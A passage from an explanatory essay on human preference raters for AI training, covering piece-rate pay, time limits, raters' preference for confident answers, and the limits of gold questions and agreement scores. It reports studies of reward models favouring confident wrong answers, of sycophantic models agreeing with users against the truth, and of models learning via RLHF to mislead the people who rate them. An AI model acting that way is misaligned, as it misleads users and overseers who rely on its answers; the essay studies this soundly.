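Possible bias and small samples make the table less reliable. The experts were the researchers themselves, who had formed the hypothesis and who acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. If they split the 300 examples evenly over the five sets of outputs, each set had about 60, and the 20.3% in the table represents about a dozen answers. The gap between crowd and researchers is about 17 points wider for assertive answers than for cautious ones, but with samples this small, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 15 points.

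The crowd's figures are also majority verdicts. In the first experiment, four raters marked each output for errors and the most common mark counted. The second used a similar setup. An error that only one of the four raters noticed would not appear in the results, so individual raters may have caught more errors than the table shows. A developer who collects one label per comparison would get one rater's judgement instead of a majority's.

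Hosking and colleagues also offer preliminary evidence about training. At the same level of overall quality, raters judged Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, more assertive than Command 52B, which Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores by another method. The models differ in many ways besides RLHF, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, which sells Command.

### A piece-rate study of human judgement

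Hosking and colleagues paid raters by the piece and did not vary time or pay. Raters earned £0.30 for each pair of outputs they scored and £0.60 for each pair they marked for errors, and median pay was more than £13 an hour. To earn £13 an hour, a rater marking errors had to finish each pair in under three minutes. In that time she had to read a prompt and two answers, then go through the list of errors for each answer. For factual errors, the instructions told her to use Wikipedia or Google. A rater giving overall scores had to finish each pair in under a minute and a half to earn the same amount.

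Bard's raters complained of deadlines as short as three minutes for one answer, and the typical rater in this study spent less than three minutes on two answers. Nobody required this pace, but every extra minute lowered the rater's hourly pay. The study does not report how often raters looked anything up, so they may have missed errors because they made few checks (a low *v*) or because their checks failed (a low *d*). Only failed checks would count against the pace explanation.

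The researchers themselves say that raters look for shortcuts, and so judge by fluency more readily than by facts that take effort to confirm. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people reviewing labels suggested by an AI, also found that reviewers had a weak tendency to report fewer errors when reporting them meant more work.

Haste can't be the whole explanation, though. Raters had the same pay and instructions for cautious and assertive answers, so haste alone should have made them miss errors in both. They missed many more in the assertive answers, so the explanation must also include how people respond to tone. The experiment is decent evidence that tone influences raters who are in a hurry, which makes *a* high. How tone affects raters with time to spare is still an open question.

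Instructions also affected the scores. Raters who marked errors before giving an overall score followed the errors more closely in that score than people who had never seen the list of questions. What people value in an answer depends partly on what they have just been asked to look for. If raters favored confident prose by fixed habit, the list should have made less difference.

### Wrong answers that people liked

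*Who Answers It Better?* (Kabir and colleagues, 2023) found a similar weakness when it compared ChatGPT's answers to coding questions with human ones. According to Hosking and colleagues' summary, 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors, but people still preferred them 39% of the time, apparently because of their wordy, chatty style. The result is weaker than it first sounds, since 39% is a minority.

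A wrong answer can also be attractive because it agrees with what the rater already believes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that training a model towards human preferences can lead to sycophancy, where the model sacrifices truthfulness to agree with users. A rater who already believes in the 1866 cable would have little reason to doubt an answer that confirms it, so she wouldn't look it up however much time she had.

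### Votes from people without a throughput target

If time pressure were the only problem, unpaid voters on public sites such as LMArena should be better than hurried workers at telling accurate answers from ones that only sound impressive.

*Search Arena* (2025) tested this with votes on chatbots that search the web and cite what they find. It sorted citations by whether the source supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it, then estimated how each kind affected an answer's chance of winning. Supporting citations helped (coefficient 0.29), and irrelevant ones helped almost as much (0.27). Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Voters who opened the links would have had a reason to treat supporting and irrelevant citations differently, so it looks as though few voters opened them.

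This is the best evidence that removing time pressure is not enough. It is weaker evidence about people who check and are still fooled, because these voters apparently didn't check. They would have lost no wages by opening a link, but they would have gained nothing either, like a rater on a flat wage whom nobody has asked to check.

Voters on *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing answers to questions about scientific literature, were more careful. They clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed, and length swayed them less, with a coefficient of 0.14 compared with 0.33 on Search Arena. A site about scientific papers probably attracts people who know some of the papers and can spot a bad citation within seconds, without opening it.

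*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports a similar result from a second set of scientific questions. Human judges preferred answers that drew on a wider variety of sources, and they penalized answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list. Judges could spot such a mismatch by scrolling down, so the penalty doesn't show that they opened any sources. Length still strongly influenced their choices, with longer answers gaining about 21 points in win rate.

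Careful reading doesn't always protect people either. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators scored answers over three rounds against detailed criteria, which is more structure than most raters get. They still relied on impressions, treating a dense answer with many references as a good one whether or not the references were credible or relevant, and they missed factual errors in the dense text.

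### Disliking doubt and trusting plain statements

Raters who trust confident answers might reward emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" or punish hedges such as "perhaps", and these two habits turn out to differ in strength. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) looked for both in four preference datasets that developers had used to train an open reward model.

Emphatic phrases gave no advantage. They appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and in pairwise comparisons, raters preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. The bias against hedging is real but small, well short of what *The Polite Liar* claims. The texts also differed in many other ways, so these figures can't show how raters would choose between two answers that were identical except for a hedge.

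Given only the opening words of a reply to a question about a capital city, the reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones –1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a plain opening with the average score would beat an average hedged one more than 99% of the time. No dataset in the study showed raters with a preference nearly that strong.

To test how readers interpret tone, the same work showed 25 people hard trivia questions about capital cities, with only the beginning of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the AI or look the answer up. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time after an emphatic opening and about as often after a plain one, so a wrong answer can seem confident without emphatic wording. After a hedge, about 90% chose to look it up.

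Other participants played 50 rounds and learned after each whether the AI had been right. When the AI hedged only its wrong answers, people learned to use the hedges almost perfectly after about 20 rounds. When it also gave a few confident wrong answers early on, people accepted them 73% of the time, and their judgement hadn't fully recovered by the end. This suggests that people can unlearn their trust in a confident tone, but only if they find out when it has misled them. Raters who never hear which of their choices were wrong can't make that adjustment.

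### When trusting tone is a sensible guess

For a rater who can't check, preferring the plain answer may be quite reasonable. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how often language models hedge without being asked to. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge carries some information. Suppose a rater sees one hedged and one unhedged answer, exactly one is correct, and the two are otherwise unrelated. The chance that the unhedged answer is the correct one is

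$$\frac{0.598 \times 0.640}{0.598 \times 0.640 + 0.402 \times 0.360} \approx 0.73$$

A rater who judged only by tone could be right nearly three times in four. Her real advantage would be smaller, because models probably hedge more on hard questions, and that doesn't help her choose between two answers to the same prompt. Judging by tone would still be more accurate than guessing at random, and it would take her a few seconds.

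In the remaining quarter, her choices all err in the same direction, so the errors don't average out. She also can't use tone to choose between two answers when neither hedges, which must be common, since 75.3% of the wrong answers in *Wrong with Confidence* contained no hedge.

On this account, raters trust a confident answer when they haven't checked the facts. A rater who had just read that a cable carried messages in 1858 would not need to judge by tone whether an answer about it was right. The judgement and pace explanations then describe the same mistake, since the pace determines how often raters have to guess and they tend to guess in favour of the confident answer.

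How much hedges help a reader depends on where the AI puts them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested two ways of placing them in a task where people decided whether to accept an AI partner's answers. In one version, the researchers, who knew the right answers, hedged only the wrong ones. People got better at telling right from wrong, and accepted correct answers about as often as before. In the other, hedges were placed using the AI's own measure of uncertainty, and 13 of 42 landed on correct answers. People were then no better at telling right from wrong than without hedges.

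*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty raised trust, satisfaction and accuracy. This counts against the idea that people always dislike doubt. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites earlier work that found wording also makes a large difference, so a result about one phrase may not hold for another.

### Reward models that still penalize doubt

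The preference for confidence has persisted since the models of 2023. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models favored answers with high stated confidence, regardless of their quality. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that every AI judge it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, had a related bias and marked answers down for expressing doubt. AI judges can also be worse than people at judging facts. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), human judges ranked the standard correct answers highest overall, while GPT-4 ranked answers with several minor factual errors above short correct ones.

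In the most detailed recent test, *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) studied five open reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public leaderboard. They took questions with known answers and added the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some of the replies. Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for the oldest model to 30.6 for the smallest of the newer ones.

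One of their comparisons, between a hedged correct answer and a wrong answer stated without hedging, matches the telegraph example almost exactly. The leaderboard's top model chose the hedged correct answer only 46% of the time on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 27% on school mathematics. When both answers were wrong, it almost never chose the hedged one.

Speed incentives don't act on a reward model directly, so if raters' haste affects its scores, it does so through the labels used in training. Those labels could reflect hurried raters, raters who disliked hedges at any speed, or the way the data was curated. The underlying language model may also have already favored confident answers. The results show that current reward models favor confidence over truth in many comparisons, but not whether raters caused this or, if they did, which kind.

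Fein and colleagues largely removed the penalty for hedging by finding the direction in each model's internal representation that separates hedged replies from plain ones, and subtracting it. The average drop in accuracy shrank to nearly zero, and performance on a general benchmark barely changed. On MMLU, the top model chose the hedged correct answer over the plain wrong one 73% of the time after the correction. A developer could therefore correct much of this bias without retraining any raters, although the correction can't supply a fact that the reward model lacks.

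Agreement with users was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model got right on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favored the wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Subtracting a direction for agreement also made them less likely to agree with users who were right.

A bias in the reward model doesn't always reach the chatbot, at least in a short run. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues used the leaderboard's top reward model to train a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The chatbot's stated confidence and accuracy didn't change, even though the reward model penalized hedges heavily. When the researchers added a penalty for long answers, the chatbot's replies became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open trivia questions. Its score on multiple-choice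 questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the damage. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), Wen and colleagues studied the more worrying case, in which training makes a model better at convincing the people who rate it.

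## The view that quality control makes up for haste

People who buy and manage ratings expect individual raters to make mistakes. They care about the quality of the whole batch, and they think a well-run project can tolerate a good deal of haste. Fast labels cost less than careful ones, so the same budget buys more. If several people rate the same item, the others can outvote one who makes a mistake. Hidden test questions, reviewers and agreement scores expose careless raters, whom the company can retrain or drop. The company also uses some ratings only to see how well a product is doing, not to train a model.

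Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe and then argue against a version of this view, in which inconsistent ratings are minor deviations that average out at scale and do no harm to the finished model. This is true of random mistakes but not of a shared habit of trusting confident answers, and most of the usual controls are better at finding raters who differ from the rest than at finding habits that raters share.

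### More labels for the same money

If a rater earns $16 an hour, the bottom of GlobalLogic's pay scale, each label costs $1.33 when she skims 12 comparisons an hour and $4 when she checks every comparison and finishes four. Counting wages alone, $12,000 buys 9,000 skimmed labels or 3,000 checked ones.

Which batch is better depends on how often skimming goes wrong. Suppose the mistakes are random, so that they favour no particular kind of answer. In 100 labels with 30 mistakes, the 30 wrong labels cancel 30 of the right ones and leave a net 40 pointing the right way, while the random scatter in the total is about as large as before. For detecting a weak pattern, *n* labels with an error rate *e* are therefore worth roughly this many perfect ones:

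$$n_{\text{eff}} = n(1 - 2e)^2$$

If 30% of the 9,000 skimmed labels are wrong, the batch is worth 1,440 perfect labels. If checking catches 80% of those errors, the checked batch has an error rate of 6%, and its 3,000 labels are worth about 2,320, so the developer would do better to pay for checking. But if only 10% of skimmed labels are wrong, the skimmed batch is worth 5,760 and the checked one about 2,760, so the developer gets about twice as much by paying for speed. The two batches are worth the same when about 24% of skimmed labels are wrong.

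The price argument therefore works well for comparisons that a quick read usually settles, such as which of two emails sounds more polite, but it is weak for those that depend on whether a date or a dose is correct. The formula also assumes that hurried raters make random mistakes. If they lean towards confident answers, buying another 6,000 of their labels won't remove that bias, because the new labels will share it.

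### More items or more raters for each

On a fixed budget, having several people rate each item means rating fewer items, since 9,000 ratings can cover 9,000 items once or 3,000 items three times. Google Research studied this choice with the Rochester Institute of Technology and published its advice in March 2026. The work is about benchmarks for comparing two models, but the budget problem is similar for training data.

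That advice comes from a simulation by Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) in *Forest vs Tree*. For each item, they drew a set of probabilities for how people would answer, such as a 70% chance of "toxic" and 30% of "not toxic", with the spread fitted to real data. They drew several simulated human answers from those probabilities and treated them as the standard. Model A's answers came from the same probabilities, and model B's came from a version mixed with noise to make B worse. They then measured how reliably a test would show that A was better, with budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings and one to 500 raters per item.

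The best split between more items and more raters per item depended on what the test measured. For measuring how often a model matched the majority's answer, adding items usually helped more than adding raters. In four of the five real datasets, the smallest number of ratings that could separate the two models worked best with one or two raters per item. For a set of social media comments rated for toxicity, this was 2,500 comments with one rater each. When the aim was to capture the whole range of opinion, the best result on the same data came from 1,000 ratings with 120 raters per comment, which covers only about eight comments.

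So a buyer who wants the majority's verdict on many items can cite this work in favour of one quick label on each. But the work is not evidence that the verdict would be true, because the simulation defines the correct answer as the one most raters would give. If three in four raters would pick the 1866 telegraph answer, a model that gives that answer is marked correct.

The researchers also assumed that raters answer independently once the probability of each answer to an item is fixed. If three in four raters would choose the wrong answer, adding raters brings the observed share closer to three in four but doesn't show that the answer is wrong. A majority vote reduces factual errors only if raters are usually right about the item and don't share their mistakes.

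Pandita and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They did not test other kinds of noise, which they consider important, and could not afford to collect new ratings to confirm the results. Their data covered toxicity, offensiveness, chatbot safety and tweets about jobs, where disagreement is often legitimate. Fact-checking is different because a question such as when the first cable carried a message has a correct answer.

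### What a gold question can catch

Gold questions, hidden tasks with known answers, give a firm a running score for each rater. If a rater fails too many, the firm can warn her, suspend her or throw out her recent labels.

How much this reveals depends on the question's wrong answer. If it is gibberish or a reply to another prompt, anyone who reads both answers will pass. Nearly all of Hosking and colleagues' raters passed a test of this kind, but crowd raters in the same study missed most factual errors in assertive answers. To catch a rater who skips checking, the question needs a wrong answer that looks right, like the one that mentions the Great Eastern.

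Suppose a rater skims 96 comparisons in a day, about five of which (5%) are gold questions, and the firm flags anyone who fails at least two. Assume she fails 2% of the gold questions if the wrong answers are obvious. If they are plausible, she picks the wrong one 60% of the time without checking and 12% of the time if she checks everything, as in the earlier example with a detection rate of 80%. The table gives each kind of rater's chance of being flagged after five gold questions.

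| Rater | Wrong answers are obvious | Wrong answers are plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 81% | 81% |
| Reads both answers but checks neither | 0.4% | 91% |
| Checks every comparison | Under 0.1% | 11% |

Obvious gold questions work well for catching raters who click without reading, but they are almost useless for catching those who read without checking. Plausible ones catch both, but they would also flag about one careful rater in nine on a given set of five. A sensible firm would therefore wait for more evidence before suspending anyone.

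A firm has reasons to prefer test questions with obvious errors. They take little work to write, whereas for a plausible one somebody has to find a convincing error and confirm the truth. Most of the firm's fastest raters would also fail the plausible ones, which is a problem if the client is waiting for a large number of ratings. And whoever writes the question can make the same mistake as the raters. If the answer key dates the first transatlantic cable to 1866, because its author searched for that date and stopped at the first page that confirmed it, then a rater who looked for earlier cables fails the question and one who skimmed passes.

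Reviewers avoid part of this problem because they look at ordinary tasks, including errors the firm didn't anticipate. But they also have to check facts, and a reviewer with five minutes per review can only skim. At the earlier rates, 100 skimmed comparisons take 500 minutes, and properly reviewing five of them takes another 75, which adds 15% to the labour. If 30 of the 100 labels are wrong, the reviewer will find one or two of them. Over a few weeks she can identify a careless rater this way, but she corrects very little of the data herself.

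### Whom agreement scores reward

An agreement score needs no answer key. The firm gives the same comparisons to two or more raters and counts how often they choose the same answer. Since two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, firms often use a score that corrects for luck. A common one is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of comparisons on which the raters agreed, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

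A low agreement score is useful because it can point to a rater who is choosing at random or has misread the instructions, or to instructions that are too vague for anyone to follow. A high score shows only that the raters are making the same choices. Two raters who always pick the more confident answer will agree on every comparison and get a perfect kappa, no matter how many of those answers are false.

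Suppose a rater who checks everything and always finds the truth joins a team of skimmers who always pick the more confident answer. If that answer is wrong in 30 comparisons out of 100, she agrees with her colleagues on the other 70. With chance agreement at 50%, her kappa with any of them is 0.4, while theirs with one another is 1. If the firm drops its lowest scorers, it will lose anyone who clicks at random first, and her next. Real skimmers' choices vary more than this, so her disadvantage would be smaller, but she would still score lower than they do.

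More elaborate statistics don't solve this problem. Ghafouri and colleagues discuss versions of the Bradley-Terry model that estimate each rater's reliability separately, so that a developer can trust some raters more than others. But without known answers, these estimates depend largely on how well a rater's choices match everyone else's, so a careful rater looks unreliable if most of the others skim. A few plausible gold questions would help that rater more than a better formula for measuring agreement.

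### Raters who disagree with themselves

A firm can also test whether a rater agrees with her own earlier ratings. This doesn't require an answer key or other raters' answers. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a 10,000-item project would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

The researchers looked for this kind of inconsistency in two public datasets. One, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. The researchers picked three pairs of prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words. In about one in six cases, a rater's scores for the two prompts in a pair were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

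The researchers grouped the prompts by theme and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided that by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary about as much within a theme as they do across all prompts. The more consistent raters, those with below-median ratios, rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the rest. Filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

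The appendix reports simulations that drew five raters at a time. Verdicts changed on 17 prompts when all five raters came from the more consistent half, and on 11 when all five came from the less consistent half.

The flips show that a majority verdict can depend heavily on which raters a firm keeps. They are not corrected factual errors, because these are ratings of harm, which no rater can settle by checking a source. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model, and their measure gives some reason to doubt it. Prompts on one theme can differ a lot in how harmful they are, yet a rater who scores every prompt about self-injury at 90 because of the subject gets a better ratio than one who reads each prompt and varies her scores to match.

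Two of their findings do bear on haste. Inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks, which are similar to obvious gold questions. The less consistent raters were also more lenient, a bias that collecting more ratings wouldn't average out. But filtering for inconsistency would do little about raters who trust confident prose, because someone who always picks the confident answer is perfectly consistent.

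### Google's account of what its ratings are for

Controls like these matter less if the ratings don't train anything, and Google described its raters' work in roughly those terms in December 2024, after TechCrunch reported that Gemini raters could no longer skip prompts beyond their expertise. They could now skip only if a large part of the prompt or answer was missing, or if the content was harmful and needed a consent form. Skipping had itself been a quality control, and one contractor objected that its purpose was to pass the task to someone better able to judge it.

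Google replied that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, the company said the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new rule need not affect Gemini's accuracy, since a rater without the expertise could still comment on formatting, for example. Google also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it had released that week to test whether a model's answers accurately reflect the material supplied.

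In September 2025 Google gave the Guardian a slightly broader statement, which Casilli reproduces. Google described the ratings as one of many aggregated data points, which "do not directly impact our algorithms or models", with the words "or models" newly added.

As with Bard, a short time limit may be fair for judging tone or layout if the facts are tested elsewhere, but not all of the work is like that. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* reports that the same contractors assess answers for truthfulness to improve Gemini, and a GlobalLogic contractor quoted earlier said she checks facts all day.

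Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro also lists human preferences among the model's training data. This doesn't contradict the company's statements, because those preferences may come from different people or from different projects at the same contractors. Google may also count a rating's effect as indirect when the rating trains a reward model that then trains Gemini.

Google says that its search raters' ratings "don't directly impact how a page or site appears in Search", but they may have an indirect effect. Raters compare the current results with those from a proposed change, and Google says on a help page that they also categorize information to improve its systems.

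A document from the US antitrust case against Google, quoted by the search-marketing blog Hobo Web, lists human raters' scores of web pages among the data behind RankEmbed, a model used in ranking. In its September opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described signals from deep-learning models such as RankEmbed as among the top-level inputs to a page's final score. So human scores helped train a system that ranks pages, even though no rater moved any particular page up or down. The court record concerns Search, so it doesn't show whether Google uses Gemini ratings in the same way.

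To settle this, an outsider would need records that follow a batch of ratings from the contractor to a training run or an evaluation report, and the raters don't have them. Tangermann reports in *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army* that one GlobalLogic rater told the Guardian they had no idea where the work was going or how it was being used. It is also unclear what happens to the note that a rater now has to add when she lacks expertise. If Google averages her score with the others and drops the note, a judgement about formatting could count as a judgement about the whole answer.

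Ratings used only for measurement can still change a product. Suppose a team tries 20 changes to a chatbot and keeps the five that raters like best. If the raters are in a hurry and prefer confident answers, the changes the team keeps will tend to make the chatbot sound more confident, even though none of the ratings were used to train it.

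## Does more time or better pay make raters catch more errors?

If a firm gave its raters twice as long for each comparison, people who blame pace for missed errors would expect many more fact-checks and far fewer wrong choices. People who blame human judgement would expect raters to read more slowly but still pick the answer that sounds confident. Those who rely on quality control might accept that each rater would improve, but would ask whether the money would have been better spent on more quick labels.

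If the pace explanation is right, a higher piece rate should do little to help raters catch errors. In the earlier example, a rater who earned $1.50 a comparison gave up $3 every time she made a ten-minute check. If the firm doubled her piece rate, she would give up $6, so skimming would pay just as well relative to checking as it did before. A bonus for being right or a longer time limit should help more.

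Raters who spend more time don't necessarily make more checks or catch more errors. A rater with ten extra minutes may reread the same two answers, or she may open a source and miss the sentence that matters. More time could raise the checking rate *v* or the detection rate *d*. It could also lower the surface preference *a*, if a little thought makes a wrong answer less attractive even without a check. The main experiments on speed and pay measured accuracy, and sometimes time taken, but not whether people looked anything up.

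### Labelling ten images a second

Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) tested extremely fast work in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*. They hired over 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed them images for a tenth of a second each. Workers pressed the space bar whenever they saw, for example, a dog. The researchers told them in the instructions that nobody expected them to catch every one.

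People react too slowly for this to work directly. In a calibration test, workers pressed the key about 0.38 seconds after the right image appeared, and by then several more had appeared. The researchers therefore used a statistical model to estimate which image each press was meant for, and combined the presses of five workers who had seen the images in different random orders.

They compared this with the usual method, in which three workers label each image at their own pace, taking 1.7 seconds on average. The rapid method took about a tenth of the total working time. Precision, the share of images labelled as showing a subject (such as a dog) that really showed it, averaged 0.97 with both methods over three subjects of varying difficulty. But recall, the share of images showing the subject that workers found, was 0.81 instead of 0.96. In another task, workers decided whether a short article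 was about a given topic. When they had two seconds instead of the 14 they took at their own pace, precision again barely changed, but recall fell from 0.94 to 0.81.

Krishna and colleagues accept the lower recall because unlabelled images are plentiful, so another picture of a dog can replace one that was missed. But when a rater misses a false statement in a comparison used for training, the comparison stays in the data and may count in favour of the wrong answer.

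The method also did badly when workers had to react to images *without* a dog. Recall was only 0.31, compared with 0.94 for spotting dogs. Slowing the images to half a second each raised recall to 0.90, but left the method only about twice as fast as the usual one. A person can spot a dog at a glance, but has to look over the whole picture to be sure there isn't one. Fact-checking an answer is more like the second task, because the rater has to check every claim before she can say that none of them is false.

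Using ten workers per image instead of five raised recall for pictures of a person riding a motorcycle to 0.96, still at about a fifth of the usual cost. People who trust quality control have this kind of result in mind. It holds because the motorcycle is in the picture, where any of the ten workers might see it. But if ten raters each spend a minute reading the 1866 telegraph answer, none of them will see the 1858 cable, because the answer doesn't mention it.

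### Thirty seconds with a document

One set of experiments seems to show that time limits improve judgement. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) asked crowd workers how relevant documents were to a search topic, and compared their answers with experts' earlier ones. Agreement was higher with a time limit than without one, and highest at 25 to 30 seconds per document.

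But the researchers used two kinds of time limit, which had different effects. With the first kind, the document disappeared after a set time, but workers could answer sooner. This limit made almost no difference to agreement on the experts' four-level scale. Kappa was 0.50 with a 15-second limit, 0.48 with a 30-second limit, and about 0.49 with no limit.

With the second kind, the document stayed on the screen for the full time and workers could not answer until it had gone. This produced a clearer gain, at least for workers in the United States, whose kappa was 0.61 with 30 seconds and 0.50 with no limit. In India it was 0.50 and 0.47. Workers who set their own pace spent a median of 13 seconds on a document, and three-quarters of their judgements took less than about 27 seconds. A compulsory 30 seconds therefore made most workers look at the document for longer than they would have chosen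 to, so the gain is at least partly evidence for slowing workers down.

The same work also tested whether many quick answers are better than a few slow ones, by splitting a fixed budget of 150 seconds of working time per document in different ways.

| Workers per document | Seconds each | Kappa, US workers | Kappa, workers in India |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 16.7 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
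| 5 | 30 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

Five answers at 30 seconds did better than 25 at six seconds in both countries, so the extra votes did not make up for the shorter time. But scores varied erratically between neighbouring settings, so the results don't establish 30 seconds as a precise optimum. In the US, 25 six-second answers did slightly better than three 50-second ones, probably in part because three votes are too few to outvote a mistake.

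*The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* (Rahbariasl, 2018) found no significant difference in quality between time limits of 15, 30 and 60 seconds on the same kind of task. People also did at least as well with a paragraph-long excerpt as with the whole document.

In all these experiments, workers had everything they needed on the screen. Judging relevance means comparing a document with a topic, and half a minute is usually enough for that. A rater who spends 30 seconds on an answer about lisinopril can tell that it is about the right drug, but to check the dose she has to know the correct one already or look it up. Even for relevance, agreement was lowest on the two most technical topics, ultraviolet damage to the eyes and carbon monoxide poisoning.

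### A second look at false headlines

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, came closer to the raters' problem, because their participants had to judge whether statements were true. They recruited 1,012 people on Mechanical Turk and showed each of them 16 headlines that had appeared on social media, half true and half false. Some participants had to judge each headline within seven seconds while remembering a pattern of five dots. They then saw the headline again and answered with no time limit and nothing to remember. Others answered only once, with no time limit.

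When people had time to think, they believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones. For political headlines, the ratio of the odds of calling a true headline accurate to the odds of calling a false one accurate was about 1.4 times higher in the second answers than in the first. For politically neutral headlines, which the researchers tested on another 623 people, the ratio was about 1.6 times higher. If a hurried reader believes 30% of false headlines, and belief in true headlines stays the same, a factor of 1.4 would lower the share of false headlines believed to about 23%.

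This counts against the strong version of the judgement view, in which time makes no difference. Participants accepted fewer false claims when they had longer to think, even though the task did not ask them to consult a source. In the earlier notation, more time lowered *a*. Participants favoured headlines that matched their party equally in quick and slow answers, so they did not use the extra time to defend what suited their politics.

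On neutral headlines, people who had first answered in a rush were worse at telling true from false on their second try than people who answered once without a time limit. If the same is true of raters, a firm will get less from extra time if it asks for a quick choice first than if it allows that time from the start.

The result is still weaker evidence about raters than it first appears. Participants in a hurry also had to remember the dots, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the time limit. Seven seconds was the average time people needed to read a headline in an earlier test, so it left almost no time for thought. A rater with five minutes for two short answers has much more time to think. She may have had most of the benefit of thinking by the time she finishes reading, but she lacks time to look something up.

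The headlines were also easier to judge than many wrong answers from a chatbot. Participants believed few of the false headlines, and a made-up headline often sounds odd on reflection. A rater could think about the 1866 telegraph answer for an hour without finding it odd or discovering that an earlier cable had carried messages.

### How long raters take over AI answers

Recent studies have recorded how long people take to compare AI-written texts, but they did not test different time limits. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took an average of about seven minutes (419 seconds) to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. Marking the passages they liked and disliked took only 9% longer, probably because choosing already required close reading. A GlobalLogic rater with five minutes per task could not finish a comparison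 like this at that speed, even if she checked no facts.

The average excludes unusually long times to leave out breaks. That is sensible, but it would also exclude the time of a rater who spent 20 minutes looking for a source. Averages calculated this way can therefore miss long fact-checks.

Other comparisons are much quicker. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports an average of 45 seconds for a simple choice between two answers, across tasks that included judging the factual accuracy of summaries. With the paper's proposed rating scheme, raters took 38 seconds, and the quality of their work declined less over long sessions. But only five people used each scheme, so these differences may be due to the raters rather than the scheme.

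*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used raters to compare pairs of stories, each about 500 words long. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds a pair. Reading the roughly 1,000 words in a pair takes a little over four minutes at ordinary speed, so the fastest rater probably wasn't reading every word with care. The researchers kept one very fast rater, a professional reader, partly because leaving that person out changed the win rates by no more than 1.9 percentage points. This shows that the average was stable, which is useful for judging how moving a story is. But a story's depth has no correct answer, so the test couldn't show whether the fast rater was missing anything.

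*Bias in the Loop* measured accuracy against known correct answers. Among people who reviewed labels suggested by an AI, time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy (below 0.04). They spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on right ones. If reviewers had noticed something odd and stopped to investigate, the wrong suggestions should have taken longer. This is evidence against the idea that raters can save their few checks for suspicious claims.

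This is weaker evidence that more time would not help, because people choose their own pace. A reviewer may be slow because she is careful, confused or taking a break. Reviewers who took longer overall also changed more labels that were already correct. Measuring the effect of an extra five minutes would require giving it to some reviewers and not to others.

### Higher pay for each task

Mason and Watts ran the best-known experiments on pay, two on Mechanical Turk in 2009. People did more tasks when the pay was higher, but did no better on each. The higher-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than those who earned less.

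How workers were paid mattered more than how much. A quota, which pays for completing a set amount of work, produced better work at a lower cost than an equivalent piece rate. This fits the pace explanation, in which the problem is payment by the piece rather than low pay itself. The fit is only partial because the workers were not choosing between a quick answer and a slow check, and this kind of quota is not a throughput target.

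Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that higher pay can improve quality. They paid 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk $0.50 each to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 inserted spelling mistakes. After accepting the task, one group learned that they would also get an unconditional $1 bonus. This group found 1.3 more mistakes on average than people who got no bonus.

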